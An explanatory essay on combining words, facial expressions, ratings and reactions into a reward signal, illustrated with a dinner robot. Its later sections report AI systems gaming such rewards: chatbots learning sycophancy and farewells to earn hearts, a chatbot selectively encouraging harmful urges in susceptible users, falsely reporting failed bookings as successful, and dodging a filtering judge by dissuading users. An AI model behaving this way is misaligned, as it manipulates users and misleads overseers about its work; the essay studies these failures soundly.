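Multitask Inverse Reward Design, or MIRD, builds such a range by mixing simulated behaviour instead of averaging the numbers in the two reward functions. It picks a random proportion, say 30%, and simulates a set of episodes, about 30% from an agent pursuing the first source's reward and the rest from an agent pursuing the second's. It then infers a single reward that would explain the whole set as if one person had produced it. This reward is one candidate, and repeating the process with other proportions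 gives the full range. A variant, MIRD-IF, also mixes in agents whose rewards combine features from both sources, such as the salt preference from one and the lentil preference from the other.

| Requirement | MIRD | MIRD-IF |
|---|---|---|
| Allows for each source being right about different features | No | Yes |
| Includes compromises between the sources | Not if they conflict on several features | Yes |
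| Keeps to what the sources agree on | Yes | Only in a weak sense |
| Gives both recommended behaviours similar weight | Yes | Yes |

MIRD guarantees that whichever reward in its range the robot pursues, the result will be no worse for Alice than if the robot had pursued the worse of the two original rewards. This guarantee is modest, because the worse of the two might be terrible, but multiplication does not provide even that, as the pasta example shows.

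The researchers tried both methods, along with five simpler ones, in a small grid world where an agent could turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then into cake or avocado toast. None of these steps could be undone. The agent was designed to avoid closing off options it might later turn out to want.

In one test, the first source gave cake a value of 3, the second gave toast 3, and both gave pasta 1. If each source might be wrong about its favourite, Alice may want neither cake nor toast, and the agent should do as MIRD-IF did and leave the flour alone in case she wants pasta. If the sources are at least right that she wants either cake or toast, the agent should make dough, as MIRD did, because both need it. The correct behaviour depends on how wrong the designer thinks the sources might be, so no method could have succeeded under both assumptions.

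In another test, one source valued only toast, at 1, and the other valued only cake, at values from 0.01 to 0.7. The ideal agent would make dough and then stop. Both versions of MIRD were the least likely to favor toast just because its number was larger, although they sometimes failed to make any dough.

These are toy problems with rewards that the researchers mostly wrote by hand, and the tests did not include an agent that could ask Alice what she meant. MIRD also makes the robot cautious when its sources conflict and confident when they agree, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge that two sources may agree on something undesirable. If Alice has guests and politely smiles at and praises a stew she dislikes, her words and face agree, so MIRD would not protect the robot from concluding that she likes it.

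### Simulated people

*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) returns to multiplication on a larger scale. It trains a neural network on four kinds of feedback at once: demonstrations of a task, comparisons between two attempts, ratings, and stops, where a person interrupts an attempt that is going badly. Each kind has its own formula for how likely a person would be to give that feedback if a certain reward were the true one. The network searches for rewards that make all the feedback likely, and estimates the uncertainty of each. Designers usually have to choose how much each kind of feedback should count, but here the formulas determine the weights.

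The researchers tested the system on three grid worlds and three standard control problems, such as landing a spacecraft. Agents trained on all four kinds of feedback scored between 94 and 100, where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is what an agent achieves with the true reward. Training a separate reward model on each kind and averaging the results did much worse on most of the tasks where the researchers compared the two, scoring 47, 55, 60 and 94. One reason is that separately trained models may put their rewards on different scales, so averaging them is like averaging metres and feet.

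The combinations also contained more feedback in total, which could explain some of their advantage. When the researchers held the total amount constant, combinations still matched or beat the best single kind on the control problems. But in the grid worlds, a single informative kind often did better than the same amount of feedback split among four kinds. In the main experiment, demonstrations alone outscored all kinds of feedback combined on the spacecraft problem, 116 to 94.

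Baur and colleagues also tested the effect of wrong formulas by making one kind of feedback noisier than the system assumed. In two grid worlds, agents that learned from that kind alone dropped to between 10% and 79% of their usual score. Agents that learned from all four kinds kept at least 90% of their usual score when the noisier kind was comparisons, ratings or stops, but only 38% to 50% when it was demonstrations.

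This is good evidence that several channels can make up for errors in one of them. But a simulation generated all the feedback, using the same formulas that the system assumes, apart from the errors the researchers added on purpose. The formulas treat the different kinds of feedback as independent once the reward is fixed, which was true in the simulation. With real people, politeness could bias several kinds at once. For example, someone might give a kind rating and also hold back from pressing stop because the robot's inventor is in the room. The results therefore only show how well fusion can work without that bias. Baur and colleagues name real human feedback, with its systematic biases, as the next step.

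### A rating for the whole conversation and a face for each remark

The strongest case for fusion with real people comes from Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation*. They used a collection of 1,656 recorded video calls in which pairs of people talked for about half an hour, then rated how positive or negative they had felt overall. A single rating does not show which remarks contributed to it, so their method, GELI, uses the listener's face to help divide the rating among the remarks.

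Their reward model reads the transcript and gives each remark a score, r. During training it tries to satisfy two demands. The scores for a whole call should add up to the listener's rating, R, and each remark's score should be close to 1 if the listener's face looked happy in response and close to 0 if it didn't. The quantity that training tries to minimise, called the loss, is a weighted sum of the two errors:

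loss = λ × (R − sum of all r)² + (1 − λ) × (face − r)², with the second part averaged over remarks

If a listener rated a call 80 and the scores add up to 70, the first error is 100. If a remark scored 0.3 and made the listener smile, its second error is 0.49. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much each error counts. The model uses the face only during training, so afterwards it can score any written remark, including one a chatbot just produced.

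The researchers first measured how closely the sum of the scores matched the ratings in calls left out of training. A model trained only on ratings had an average squared error of 172, one trained only on faces had 1,546, and one trained on both had 177. Guessing the average rating every time would have given 245.

Taking the square roots of these figures gives a typical error of about 13 points for the rating model, about 13 for the combined model, and about 16 for guessing the average, on a scale that runs to 100. So the ratings helped a little, but adding the face did not.

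The face model's 1,546 corresponds to an error of about 39 points, but this probably makes faces look less informative than they are. The model learned to score each remark between 0 and 1, and it was not trained to make the sum of those scores match a 100-point scale. If two listeners enjoy their calls equally and smile at 40% of the remarks, the scores will add up to about 40 for a call with 100 remarks and about 80 for one with 200. Much of the error may therefore come from call length and the choice of units. Someone would have to rescale the totals to find out how much faces reveal about the rating.

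Adding facial expressions helped the model tell remarks apart. The model trained only on ratings gave nearly every remark the same score, which is a safe way to get the total right. It scored remarks that drew a happy face only 0.007 higher than the rest, compared with 0.063 for the combined model. The difference was 0.087 for people who read the transcript and guessed whether each remark would please the listener.

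Lee and colleagues then used each reward model to train Llama 2, an open chatbot model from Meta, and asked 300 online workers to compare replies without knowing where they came from. For each of eight descriptions, the workers marked every reply that fit. The table shows the percentage of replies they marked for five of the descriptions.

| Training | Would make the listener feel positive | Would talk to it again | Interesting | Specific | Makes sense |
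|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 27 | 28 | 24 | 77 | 80 |
| Rating only | 16 | 11 | 18 | 69 | 69 |
| Face only | 25 | 26 | 19 | 68 | 90 |
| Rating and face | 44 | 42 | 38 | 80 | 81 |

Training the chatbot on ratings alone made it worse on all eight measures, and training it on faces alone made it worse on five. Only training on both clearly beat the base model. It raised all eight scores, though the gains in being specific and making sense were small. On a different set of conversations, written by a language model, it raised seven of the eight, though mostly by around four or five points.

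The two signals each did harm alone but helped when combined, probably because they provided different information. The rating set the total credit, and the face helped determine which remarks received it. Kaufmann and colleagues use the term "supplementary feedback" for signals that contain too little information to train a reward model alone but are useful alongside a better signal. They do not put facial reactions in that category, but faces behaved much like supplementary feedback in this experiment.

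These results are tentative for three reasons. The researchers only had enough computing power to train each model once, and a second run can turn out quite differently. The workers judged written replies to a stranger's conversation, and some of their judgments were odd. They marked the real person's reply as likely to make the listener feel positive only 16% of the time, well below the rate for the untrained chatbot's replies, perhaps because transcribed speech is full of "uh huh" and "yeah". Finally, the faces belonged to people talking to other people, and someone who smiles at a human partner's story may not smile at the same words from a machine, or may smile for different reasons.

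The recordings also contain very little disapproval. Only about 2% of the ratings were below 50, and more than three quarters were 70 or higher. Software classed about 40% of the facial expressions as happy, and some of those smiles must have been polite. GELI can't separate polite smiles from sincere ones. If a bored listener smiles at every remark and then gives the call a low rating, the method weights the smiles against the rating using λ, which is the same for every listener.

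Lee and colleagues trained one version on the sentiment of what listeners said, but they never combined it with facial expressions. Their success came from pairing faces with a rating that people gave after the call, when they had less reason to be nice. A dinner robot might do something similar by asking its owner for one private rating at the end of the week and using their expressions at the table to estimate which dinners led to that rating. That would help only if the owner's smiles depended more on the food than on the company.

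## What an agent learns when the combined signal is its reward

Once a robot's estimate of approval becomes its reward, the robot starts to influence the words and smiles it learns from. If it tells a joke while putting down the plate, it will probably see more smiles, whatever is on the plate.

Even when an extra channel improves the estimate of a person's approval, it can make the reward easier or harder to game, depending on what the robot has to do to raise the score in each channel.

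### Cooking and charm

Suppose the robot divides its effort between work, such as seasoning the stew properly, and charm, such as jokes and compliments. Call the share that goes into work x and the share that goes into charm y, so x + y = 1. The owner's words and smiles each produce a score that depends on both:

words = 0.6x + 0.3y

smiles = 0.2x + 0.9y

A robot trained on the words alone earns 0.6 for each unit of work and 0.3 for each unit of charm, so it will learn to put all its effort into cooking. If the designer averages the two channels, the reward becomes 0.4x + 0.6y, and the robot will learn to put all its effort into charm. Adding the camera therefore makes the owner's dinners worse, though the robot's jokes improve.

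A second owner gushes at any compliment but smiles mainly at good food:

words = 0.4x + 0.6y

smiles = 0.7x + 0.1y

Adding the camera helps in this case. A robot trained on words alone would learn only to charm. Averaging the word and face signals gives a reward of 0.55x + 0.35y, where x is cooking and y is charm, so cooking earns more.

| Owner and reward | Earned by work | Earned by charm | What the robot learns |
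|---|---|---|---|
| First owner, words alone | 0.60 | 0.30 | Cooking |
| First owner, average | 0.40 | 0.60 | Charm |
| Second owner, words alone | 0.40 | 0.60 | Charm |
| Second owner, average | 0.55 | 0.35 | Cooking |

What the robot learns depends on how much more one kind of effort earns than the other in each channel. Work earns 0.3 more than charm in the first owner's words but 0.7 less in their smiles, so the words would need more than 70% of the weight to keep the robot cooking. If charm earns more than work in every channel, no weighting will keep it cooking, and neither will any other rule that gives a higher reward for higher scores.

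The robot switches completely in this example because the tenth joke earns as much reward as the first. If returns diminish, it will divide its effort. For instance, with square roots in place of x and y, the first owner's robot would spend 80% of its effort on cooking when it trains on words and about 31% when it trains on the average.

Testing the channels in advance may not reveal the problem. Suppose the designer tests them on an early robot that knows no jokes, so that only the quality of the cooking varies. Words and smiles both score higher when the food is better, and averaging them reduces random error, so the camera looks like an improvement. The 0.9 for charm has no effect until the robot starts telling jokes.

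### Several tasks and one incentive

Economists have studied this problem in the design of wages. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies employees who have several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure well. One of its examples is the debate over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Such pay might make teachers work harder at preparing pupils for the test, but might also make them spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the test doesn't measure.

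Pay in this model affects where people put their attention as well as how hard they work. A teacher who cares only about total effort will spend no time on discussion if an hour of test practice pays more than an hour of discussion. An employer who wants both has to pay equally for each. If the employer can't measure one, it may be better to weaken the incentive for the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why employers sometimes pay fixed wages even when they have good, objective measures of output and their employees respond strongly to incentives.

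The dinner robot's designer is in a similar position, with words and smiles as the two measures of performance. The second owner's smiles are worth adding because they reward cooking that the owner's words undervalue. The first owner's smiles mostly reward charm, so adding them leads the robot to put less effort into the stew, even if the camera reads them accurately.

A fixed reward wouldn't work for the robot, though. Teachers on a fixed salary still teach because they take some pride in it or enjoy it, but a robot that gets the same reward for every dinner learns nothing about which dinners to cook.

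### Is a fused reward as weak as its easiest channel?

Security researchers ask a similar question about biometric systems, which identify people by traits such as fingerprints and faces. Suppose a door lock scores each of these two traits from 0 to 1. The owner usually scores 0.8 on both, and a stranger scores 0.2 on both. A lock that uses only the face and opens at 0.5 keeps the stranger out. So does a lock that adds the two scores and opens at 1.0, because the stranger's total is only 0.4. But if the stranger brings a good copy of the owner's fingerprint, the total is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0 and the door opens. Against this stranger, the lock with two traits is weaker than the one that uses only the face, which stays shut because the face score is still 0.2.

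Researchers have found the same weakness in real biometric systems. Designers often assume that an impostor has to fake every trait, and a rule that works well under that assumption may admit someone who fakes just one. Researchers have also fooled classifiers that combine several inputs, such as video and sound, by tampering with only one. Training a classifier on examples with one corrupted input can make it harder to fool this way.

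The security of a lock that checks two traits depends on how it combines them. If either match opens the lock, it is as weak as the trait that is easier to fake. If both must match, a copied fingerprint alone won't open it, but the lock will reject its real owner more often. If each reading recognizes the owner 95% of the time and the failures are independent, the lock will shut the owner out on about one attempt in ten.

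Averaging words and smiles lets a very high score in one channel make up for a low score in the other, as adding the lock's scores does. A designer could instead use the lower of the two scores. The first owner's robot would then do best by putting 60% of its effort into cooking, compared with none under the average. But the second owner's robot would put 62.5% into cooking, compared with all of it under the average, so the stricter rule is not always better.

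The research on locks and classifiers applies to words and faces only by analogy. An impostor has to fake a fingerprint, and the fake doesn't change the impostor's face. A robot that tells a joke gets a real smile from its owner, who may also speak more warmly about the stew while laughing. The robot could then raise both channels at once, and requiring both to be positive would offer little protection.

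### Hibbard's proposal and the smiley faces

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed this kind of reward for superintelligent machines. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) argued that laws for robots, such as Isaac Asimov's, would always be ambiguous, and that a superintelligent machine might look for loopholes in them. He wanted to give such machines emotions to learn from instead. Designers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build this ability into more powerful machines, so that human happiness reinforced their behaviour and unhappiness discouraged it.

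Hibbard also suggested rewarding predictions of future happiness and measures of quality of life such as health and wealth. He warned against reducing these rewards to one number, such as average happiness, because a machine could raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people. He took as his example a mother who values each of her children and focuses on whichever one needs her most.

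In 2006 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, circulated a draft book chapter criticising the proposal. He asked whether a superintelligence with this reward would fill the galaxy with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces".

Hibbard (2006) replied by email that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, they could also build a system that recognised human expressions more accurately than people do, and that this system would not mistake a molecular smiley for a face. He added that he had already revised his design in 2004 so that the machine would keep relearning how to recognise people and their happiness, and people's agreement would reinforce what it learned. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by imagining a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley from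 a human face.

Yudkowsky (2006) answered that the problem was general to learning from examples. While the machine is too weak to make molecular smileys, nobody can teach it that they don't count. By the time it can make them in vast numbers, they will far outweigh people's frowns. He also objected to picturing the machine as someone who reads its code and returns it if the result looks foolish. "The AI *is* the code," he wrote. He saw no relevant difference in the revised design.

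In a later essay, *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky set out the argument about examples in more detail. Suppose the training pictures show smiles, frowns, cats and cars. One rule accepts only human smiles, and another also accepts molecular smileys. Both rules fit every picture, so the pictures can't determine which one the machine will learn. The first rule seems obvious to people because they already know what they want the machine to do.

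Hibbard had a reasonable point about accuracy. A recogniser trained on many drawings and photographs of smiles could learn not to count them as real smiles, and a robot using it couldn't earn rewards by holding up a picture of its smiling owner. But training favours any behaviour that the recogniser scores too highly, so even rare errors matter if the robot can find a way to cause them repeatedly.

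The more important objection in *Magical Categories* applies even if the recogniser is perfect. A weak machine can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it will seem to work as intended. A sufficiently powerful one could get more smiles more easily by wiring people's faces into permanent smiles, which the recogniser would still identify correctly.

A machine might therefore be able to explain that a forced smile isn't a sign of happiness and still produce forced smiles, because they increase its reward. Hibbard could answer that he wanted to reward happiness, not smiles, so the machine's knowledge of the difference should affect the reward. His revised design partly does this by letting people correct the machine's idea of happiness. Yudkowsky responded that the machine could then mass-produce things resembling a person who says "yes, that's happiness".

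Today's chatbots provide evidence for both sides. They usually do what people mean even when an instruction is loosely worded, which suggests that training can teach a system to act on people's intentions as well as recognise them. But chatbots have also learned to flatter when developers trained them on users' reactions.

A better camera would prevent only the cruder kinds of gaming by the dinner robot. The first owner's smiles at the jokes are real, so a perfect recogniser would still score them at 0.9 for each unit of charm. Adding the owner's voice and posture might not help either, since a good joke affects those too. Hibbard's health measures are more promising, because charm doesn't change how much salt is in a stew.

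### Hearts for saying goodbye

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's test of what happens when a real product's reward includes its users' reactions. The product was the Meta AI chatbot, which lets users press and hold a message to attach a heart, called a Love Reaction. The experiment involved only text, with no voices or faces, but people seem to use these hearts rather like a smile, and often attach one to close a conversation warmly.

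Only about one message in a thousand receives a heart. The researchers chose this signal partly because new users who gave more hearts were more likely to keep using the chatbot. When the share of messages with hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. People who enjoy chatbots may both give more hearts and stay longer, so this doesn't show that earning more hearts makes people stay.

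A reward model trained on a million examples, a tenth of which had hearts, was good at predicting whether a message would get one. Across ten versions of the chatbot not trained directly on hearts, the model's average score correlated at 0.95 with changes in how many hearts users gave.

Han and colleagues then trained three chatbots in the same way except for the weight on predicted hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The helpfulness score always had a weight of 0.7, and the safety score 0.3. Each of the three scores applied only to replies to its own set of prompts. The researchers tested each chatbot on at least a million prompts from live users.

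| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Love Reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe responses in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |

Both chatbots trained on hearts became more cheerful, said goodbye more often, and ended their replies with about half as many follow-up questions. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, so the chatbots had learned to bring about the moment when people give hearts. One chatbot answered a user's greeting by saying that it had been nice chatting and wishing them a wonderful day. When a user typed gibberish, the chatbot with the highest weight said goodbye repeatedly.

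The farewells probably account for little of the increase in hearts. For every 10,000 replies, the highest weight added about 208 containing "bye" and about 2.8 hearts. Replies usually get hearts at a rate of one in a thousand. If those with "bye" got them at twice that rate, the extra farewells would explain only about 0.2 of the 2.8. Most of the rest presumably came from the warmer tone. The biggest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where people may want that tone.

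The fall in helpfulness is harder to dismiss because the score fell further as the weight on hearts rose. Han and colleagues describe it as a 16% drop at the highest weight, but the percentage means little because the score has no natural zero. They had found that hearts and helpfulness generally went together, yet training harder for hearts reduced helpfulness. They explain that a fixed amount of training has to serve all three goals, so more training for hearts leaves less for helpfulness, just as raising x lowers y when x + y = 1.

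The reward model still predicted hearts reasonably well after training. Its average score rose by 18% and 33% for the two chatbots, while actual hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. The main failure was therefore in using hearts as the reward, rather than in predicting them. People often use hearts to say goodbye, and hearts have the same weakness as the reward Yudkowsky criticised.

In *CharacterFlywheel*, a later Meta project, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) developed chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They similarly judged models of users' reactions unsuitable as a direct reward, partly because people tend to give a thumbs up at the end of a chat, when flattery is common. Users also often give a thumbs up to the final answer but not to a clarifying question, which teaches a model not to ask. If its owner smiles at a plate of food but never at the question "how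 much salt would you like?", the dinner robot could also learn not to ask.

Even Nie and colleagues' main reward, which came from trained annotators' preferences, could be over-optimized. Version 12 of the chatbot beat its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons according to a reward model trained on users' conversations, but in only 43.7% according to one trained on internal conversations. The average, 57.2%, would have looked like a modest success. When the company released version 12, the measure of engagement depth fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a large gap between the two reward models as a warning.

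*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) predicts several kinds of user behaviour separately, so that developers can see which one a model has learned to exploit.

### Small changes that add up

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April.

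According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, the first owner's robot cooks as long as the words carry more than 70% of the weight. Suppose they start at 80%, and two engineers each propose moving 8 percentage points from words to smiles. Either change alone leaves the words at 72%, so the robot keeps cooking and both engineers report that their change is safe. With both changes, the words fall to 64% and the robot switches to charming its owner.

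A small preference for flattery can have a large effect once training selects for it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benade and Procaccia, 2026) defines sycophancy as the tendency to endorse a user's false belief when the user's message reveals it, and studies how optimisation changes that tendency. One way to optimise is to generate several replies and keep the one with the highest reward. Suppose a tenth of a model's replies flatter the user, and the reward model always scores these slightly higher than the others. The highest-scoring of four replies will then be flattering 34% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 16 will be flattering 81% of the time.

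OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good before release, and a small group of trial users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and sided with the users. The users' approval was weak evidence that the new reward was sound, because the reward came partly from users' approval. A trial that counted smiles would have the same weakness, because a dinner robot that had learned to tell jokes would do well in it.

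OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither statement reports an experiment that removed one change at a time, and the company calls its explanation an early assessment. It is therefore unclear how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed, or whether the model would have become sycophantic without them.

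Adding a reaction to the reward does not always end this way. It helped Lee and colleagues' chatbot, but there the faces only determined how to divide up a rating that people had given separately. OpenAI's model could earn reward directly from a thumbs up, and Meta's could from a heart.

### Learning whom to please

The effort example assumes that the robot treats everyone alike, but some people are easier to charm than others. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a chatbot would learn to exploit those differences. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs up and thumbs down from users simulated by another language model.

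In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. When every user rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage them. The researchers then made only some users reward encouragement, and added hints to those users' descriptions that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving the rest appropriate advice. It still learned to do this when the descriptions did not say that anyone was gullible.

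Averages hide this behaviour. A developer who checked conversations with 50 random users would have a 36% chance of seeing none from the susceptible 2%. The trained chatbots often did no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, the tests showed no difference between them.

Williams and colleagues also tried adding a second judge, another language model that removed harmful conversations from the training data no matter how much the user had liked them. In a setting where the chatbot had to book tickets with a faulty tool, it had learned to say that failed bookings had succeeded. With the judge in place, it stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Users still didn't complain, and the judge didn't remove these conversations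 from the training data.

All these users were simulated, and the researchers deliberately chose settings where manipulation would earn reward, some of which they acknowledge are unrealistic. The experiments show that an agent can learn through ordinary training to identify the few people on whom manipulation works, but they don't measure how many real users would reward it.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* what happens when the model can't tell who those people are. They trained a chatbot, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to improve the emotional reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. Then they tested it on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the writer was at fault.

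Before training, the chatbot told about 34% of the writers at fault that they were not in the wrong. That figure rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the share of training users who wanted validation. The chatbot could still distinguish writers who were at fault from those who were not as well as before, but it became more likely to side with both. Asking to be told if they were wrong barely helped writers at fault. The rise was 11 points for those who asked and 13 points for those who made no request.

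When users stated their wishes during training, the chatbot sided with at least 96% of those who asked for validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with those at fault who had other goals.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a different measure of success would help. They replaced the users' emotional reactions with a rating of the whole conversation from another model, which had no access to the users' private wishes or emotion scores. When half the users in training wanted validation, endorsement of writers who were at fault and had asked for honesty still rose, by 13 points instead of 17. The rater had access to the users' replies, and its ratings correlated with the emotion scores at 0.76. Its ratings probably reflected the preference for validation in those replies, and a second signal gives little protection against a bias it shares with the first.

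The users were again simulated, and the researchers mainly used one small model. It is unclear how far the risk extends to the best current systems. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that training on human feedback may reward models for manipulating users, but finds mixed evidence that tailoring messages to individuals makes them more persuasive. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) measured how often finished assistants pushed users, including vulnerable ones. The rate for Gemini-3-Flash ranged from 16% to 95% across five test conditions, while the rate for GPT-6.1-sol never exceeded 2.1%. Models evidently differ a lot, but these figures don't show which part of their training made the difference.

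These results suggest another way extra channels could make gaming easier for a dinner robot. The camera and microphone that supply its reward also show it whom it is serving and how that person responds. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, guesses about what a user wanted, based on their first message, were correct only about 63% of the time, where chance would be 50%. A robot that has watched a family eat for a year could probably guess better. If one of four family members beams at every compliment, the robot might learn to flatter that person and just cook for the others, who would have no reason to think anything was wrong.

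## What a system can do when the channels disagree

When an owner's words and face disagree, a designer can have the robot believe the words, believe the face, average the two, count the reaction as approval only if both are positive, learn nothing from that dinner, or ask the owner. Asking is the most promising option, though questions can annoy people, and polite people may hide their disapproval when asked.

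### Believing the words or the face

The best reason to believe the words is that the owner controls them. An owner who knows that the robot relies only on words can get fewer lentils by asking, or can keep quiet to spare their partner's feelings. The robot also doesn't need a camera. But it will misread polite or sarcastic praise, and it will have little to learn from, because people seldom say whether they approve unless asked.

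Relying on the owner's face would give the robot evidence at every dinner without any effort from the owner, and would catch some sarcasm. But people often show nothing even when they have noticed a mistake. In *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (Janssens, De Bock and colleagues, 2025), 40 people each had six conversations about recipes with Furhat, a robot with a human-like head. The robot sometimes interrupted, said too much or too little, or made irrelevant remarks. After each exchange, people pressed a button to show whether they thought the robot had made a mistake, and they reported one in 27% of about 2,600 exchanges.

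The researchers trained programs to predict these reports from people's faces. Given one exchange with a reported mistake and one without, the best program would give the first a higher score 48% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The same method reached 78% on short clips of people who were obviously confused or neutral, so it could detect confusion when a face showed it. Seventeen people who watched 20 of the exchanges without sound were right 56% of the time, less than the 70% they would have scored by always answering "no mistake".

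The button may have made this result worse than it would be at dinner, because people who can report a mistake with a button have less reason to frown. The participants also expected mistakes, and the robot never reacted to their expressions. Still, people can notice an odd remark from a robot and let it pass, as they might with a bland stew. A robot that relied on facial expressions would often mistake their blank faces for contentment.

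### Averaging, or insisting on both

Averaging the channels' scores reduces random error but hides disagreement. Approval scores of 0.9 for the words and 0.1 for the face average 0.5, and so do two scores of 0.5, but only the first pair gives the robot a reason to investigate.

It can also reward charm, as it did with the owner whose words score 0.6x + 0.3y and whose smiles score 0.2x + 0.9y. Here x is the share of effort that goes into cooking and y is the share that goes into charm. Since x + y = 1, the words score is 0.3 + 0.3x, which rises with more cooking, and the smiles score is 0.9 − 0.7x, which falls.

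If the designer rewards only the lower of the two scores, the robot settles at x = 0.6, as before, because both scores are 0.48 there. More effort on cooking would lower the smiles score, and less would lower the words score.

Another option is to maximise the average but require a words score of at least 0.5. The average, 0.6 − 0.2x, falls as the robot cooks more, so the robot chooses the smallest x that meets the requirement, which is 0.67.

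The table shows how much effort goes into cooking under each rule. The second owner gushes at compliments but smiles at good food. The third responds to charm in both channels, with words equal to 0.4x + 0.6y and smiles equal to 0.2x + 0.9y.

| Reward | First owner | Second owner | Third owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words alone | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Smiles alone | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Average | 0% | 100% | 0% |
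| Lower of the two | 60% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Average, with words at least 0.5 | 67% | 50% | 0% |

The last two rules get some cooking from the robot whichever of the first two owners it has, but never as much as the best single channel would. The minimum words score does harm with the second owner, because that owner's words respond more to charm than to cooking and the robot has to put half its effort into charm to reach 0.5. A designer who sets a minimum therefore needs to know which channel charm affects less.

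Neither rule helps with the third owner. Moving effort from cooking to charm raises both of that owner's scores, so it also raises the lower one. A robot that only charms scores 0.6 on words, which already meets the minimum. Raising the minimum to 0.6 would forbid cooking. To get any cooking, the designer needs a measure on which cooking earns more than charm, such as whether the owner orders the dish again.

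Requiring two good scores also penalises people whose faces move little. If Parkinson's disease keeps an owner's smile score near zero, the lower of the two scores will be near zero however warm the praise, and the robot will learn nothing from it.

### Learning nothing from a contradiction

The robot could instead treat a contradiction as a sign that it doesn't understand the owner, and leave its estimate of the stew unchanged. It would then avoid giving up a good recipe because the owner was tired, or repeating a bad one because they were polite.

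Skipping the dinners at which words and face disagree leaves the robot with a biased sample, because it discards disliked dinners at which the owner's politeness slipped in one channel. In the earlier example of polite company, the owner praised 80% of the dinners they disliked and smiled at 80% of them. If praise and smiles are independent at such dinners, then out of every 100, the owner does both at 64, neither at 4, and only one at 32. A robot that skips those 32 will record approval after 64 of the remaining 68, or 94%. If it had believed the words alone, it would have recorded approval after 80%.

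A robot could also learn to use this rule to escape criticism. If the owner says the stew is too salty while laughing at a joke, the complaint no longer counts. The designer can prevent this by always counting complaints and skipping only praise given with a cold expression. This fits the evidence that people say nice things they don't mean more often than they invent faults, though the robot would sometimes take a friendly insult seriously.

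Multitask Inverse Reward Design also responds to conflict by keeping several possible rewards open. This is useful if later evidence can show which one is right, and the most direct way to get that evidence is to ask the person.

### When a question is worth asking

A robot should ask a question only if the answer could change what it does and the change would be worth the interruption. Unhelkar, Li and Shah warn in *Decision-Making for Bidirectional Communication in Sequential Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* that a robot that communicates too freely can overload people's attention, which harms both their performance and their trust in it.

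Suppose the robot is deciding whether to serve the stew four more times. Each serving is worth +1 if the owner likes the stew and −1 if they don't. Another dish is worth 0, and asking a question subtracts 0.5. The robot starts with even odds that the owner likes the stew, so without asking, the expected value of serving the stew is 0.

When the owner is alone, they say they would like the stew again after 90% of the dinners they liked and 10% of those they didn't. If the robot serves the stew again only after a "yes", it gains 4 points 45% of the time and loses 4 points 5% of the time, for an average gain of 1.6. This is well above the 0.5 points it loses by asking. With guests at the table, the owner says "yes" after 95% of the dinners they liked and 80% of those they didn't. The average gain is then only 0.3, less than the robot loses by asking, so it should wait to ask until the guests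 have gone.

If the robot is already 90% sure that the owner likes the stew, it shouldn't ask, even when they are alone, because neither answer would give it a reason to change its plan. A "no" would lower its estimate only to 50%, at which point serving the stew is no worse than serving something else.

These calculations assume that the answer is independent of what the owner has already said. But someone who has just called the stew lovely will probably say the same a minute later, so asking "did you like it?" again would achieve little.

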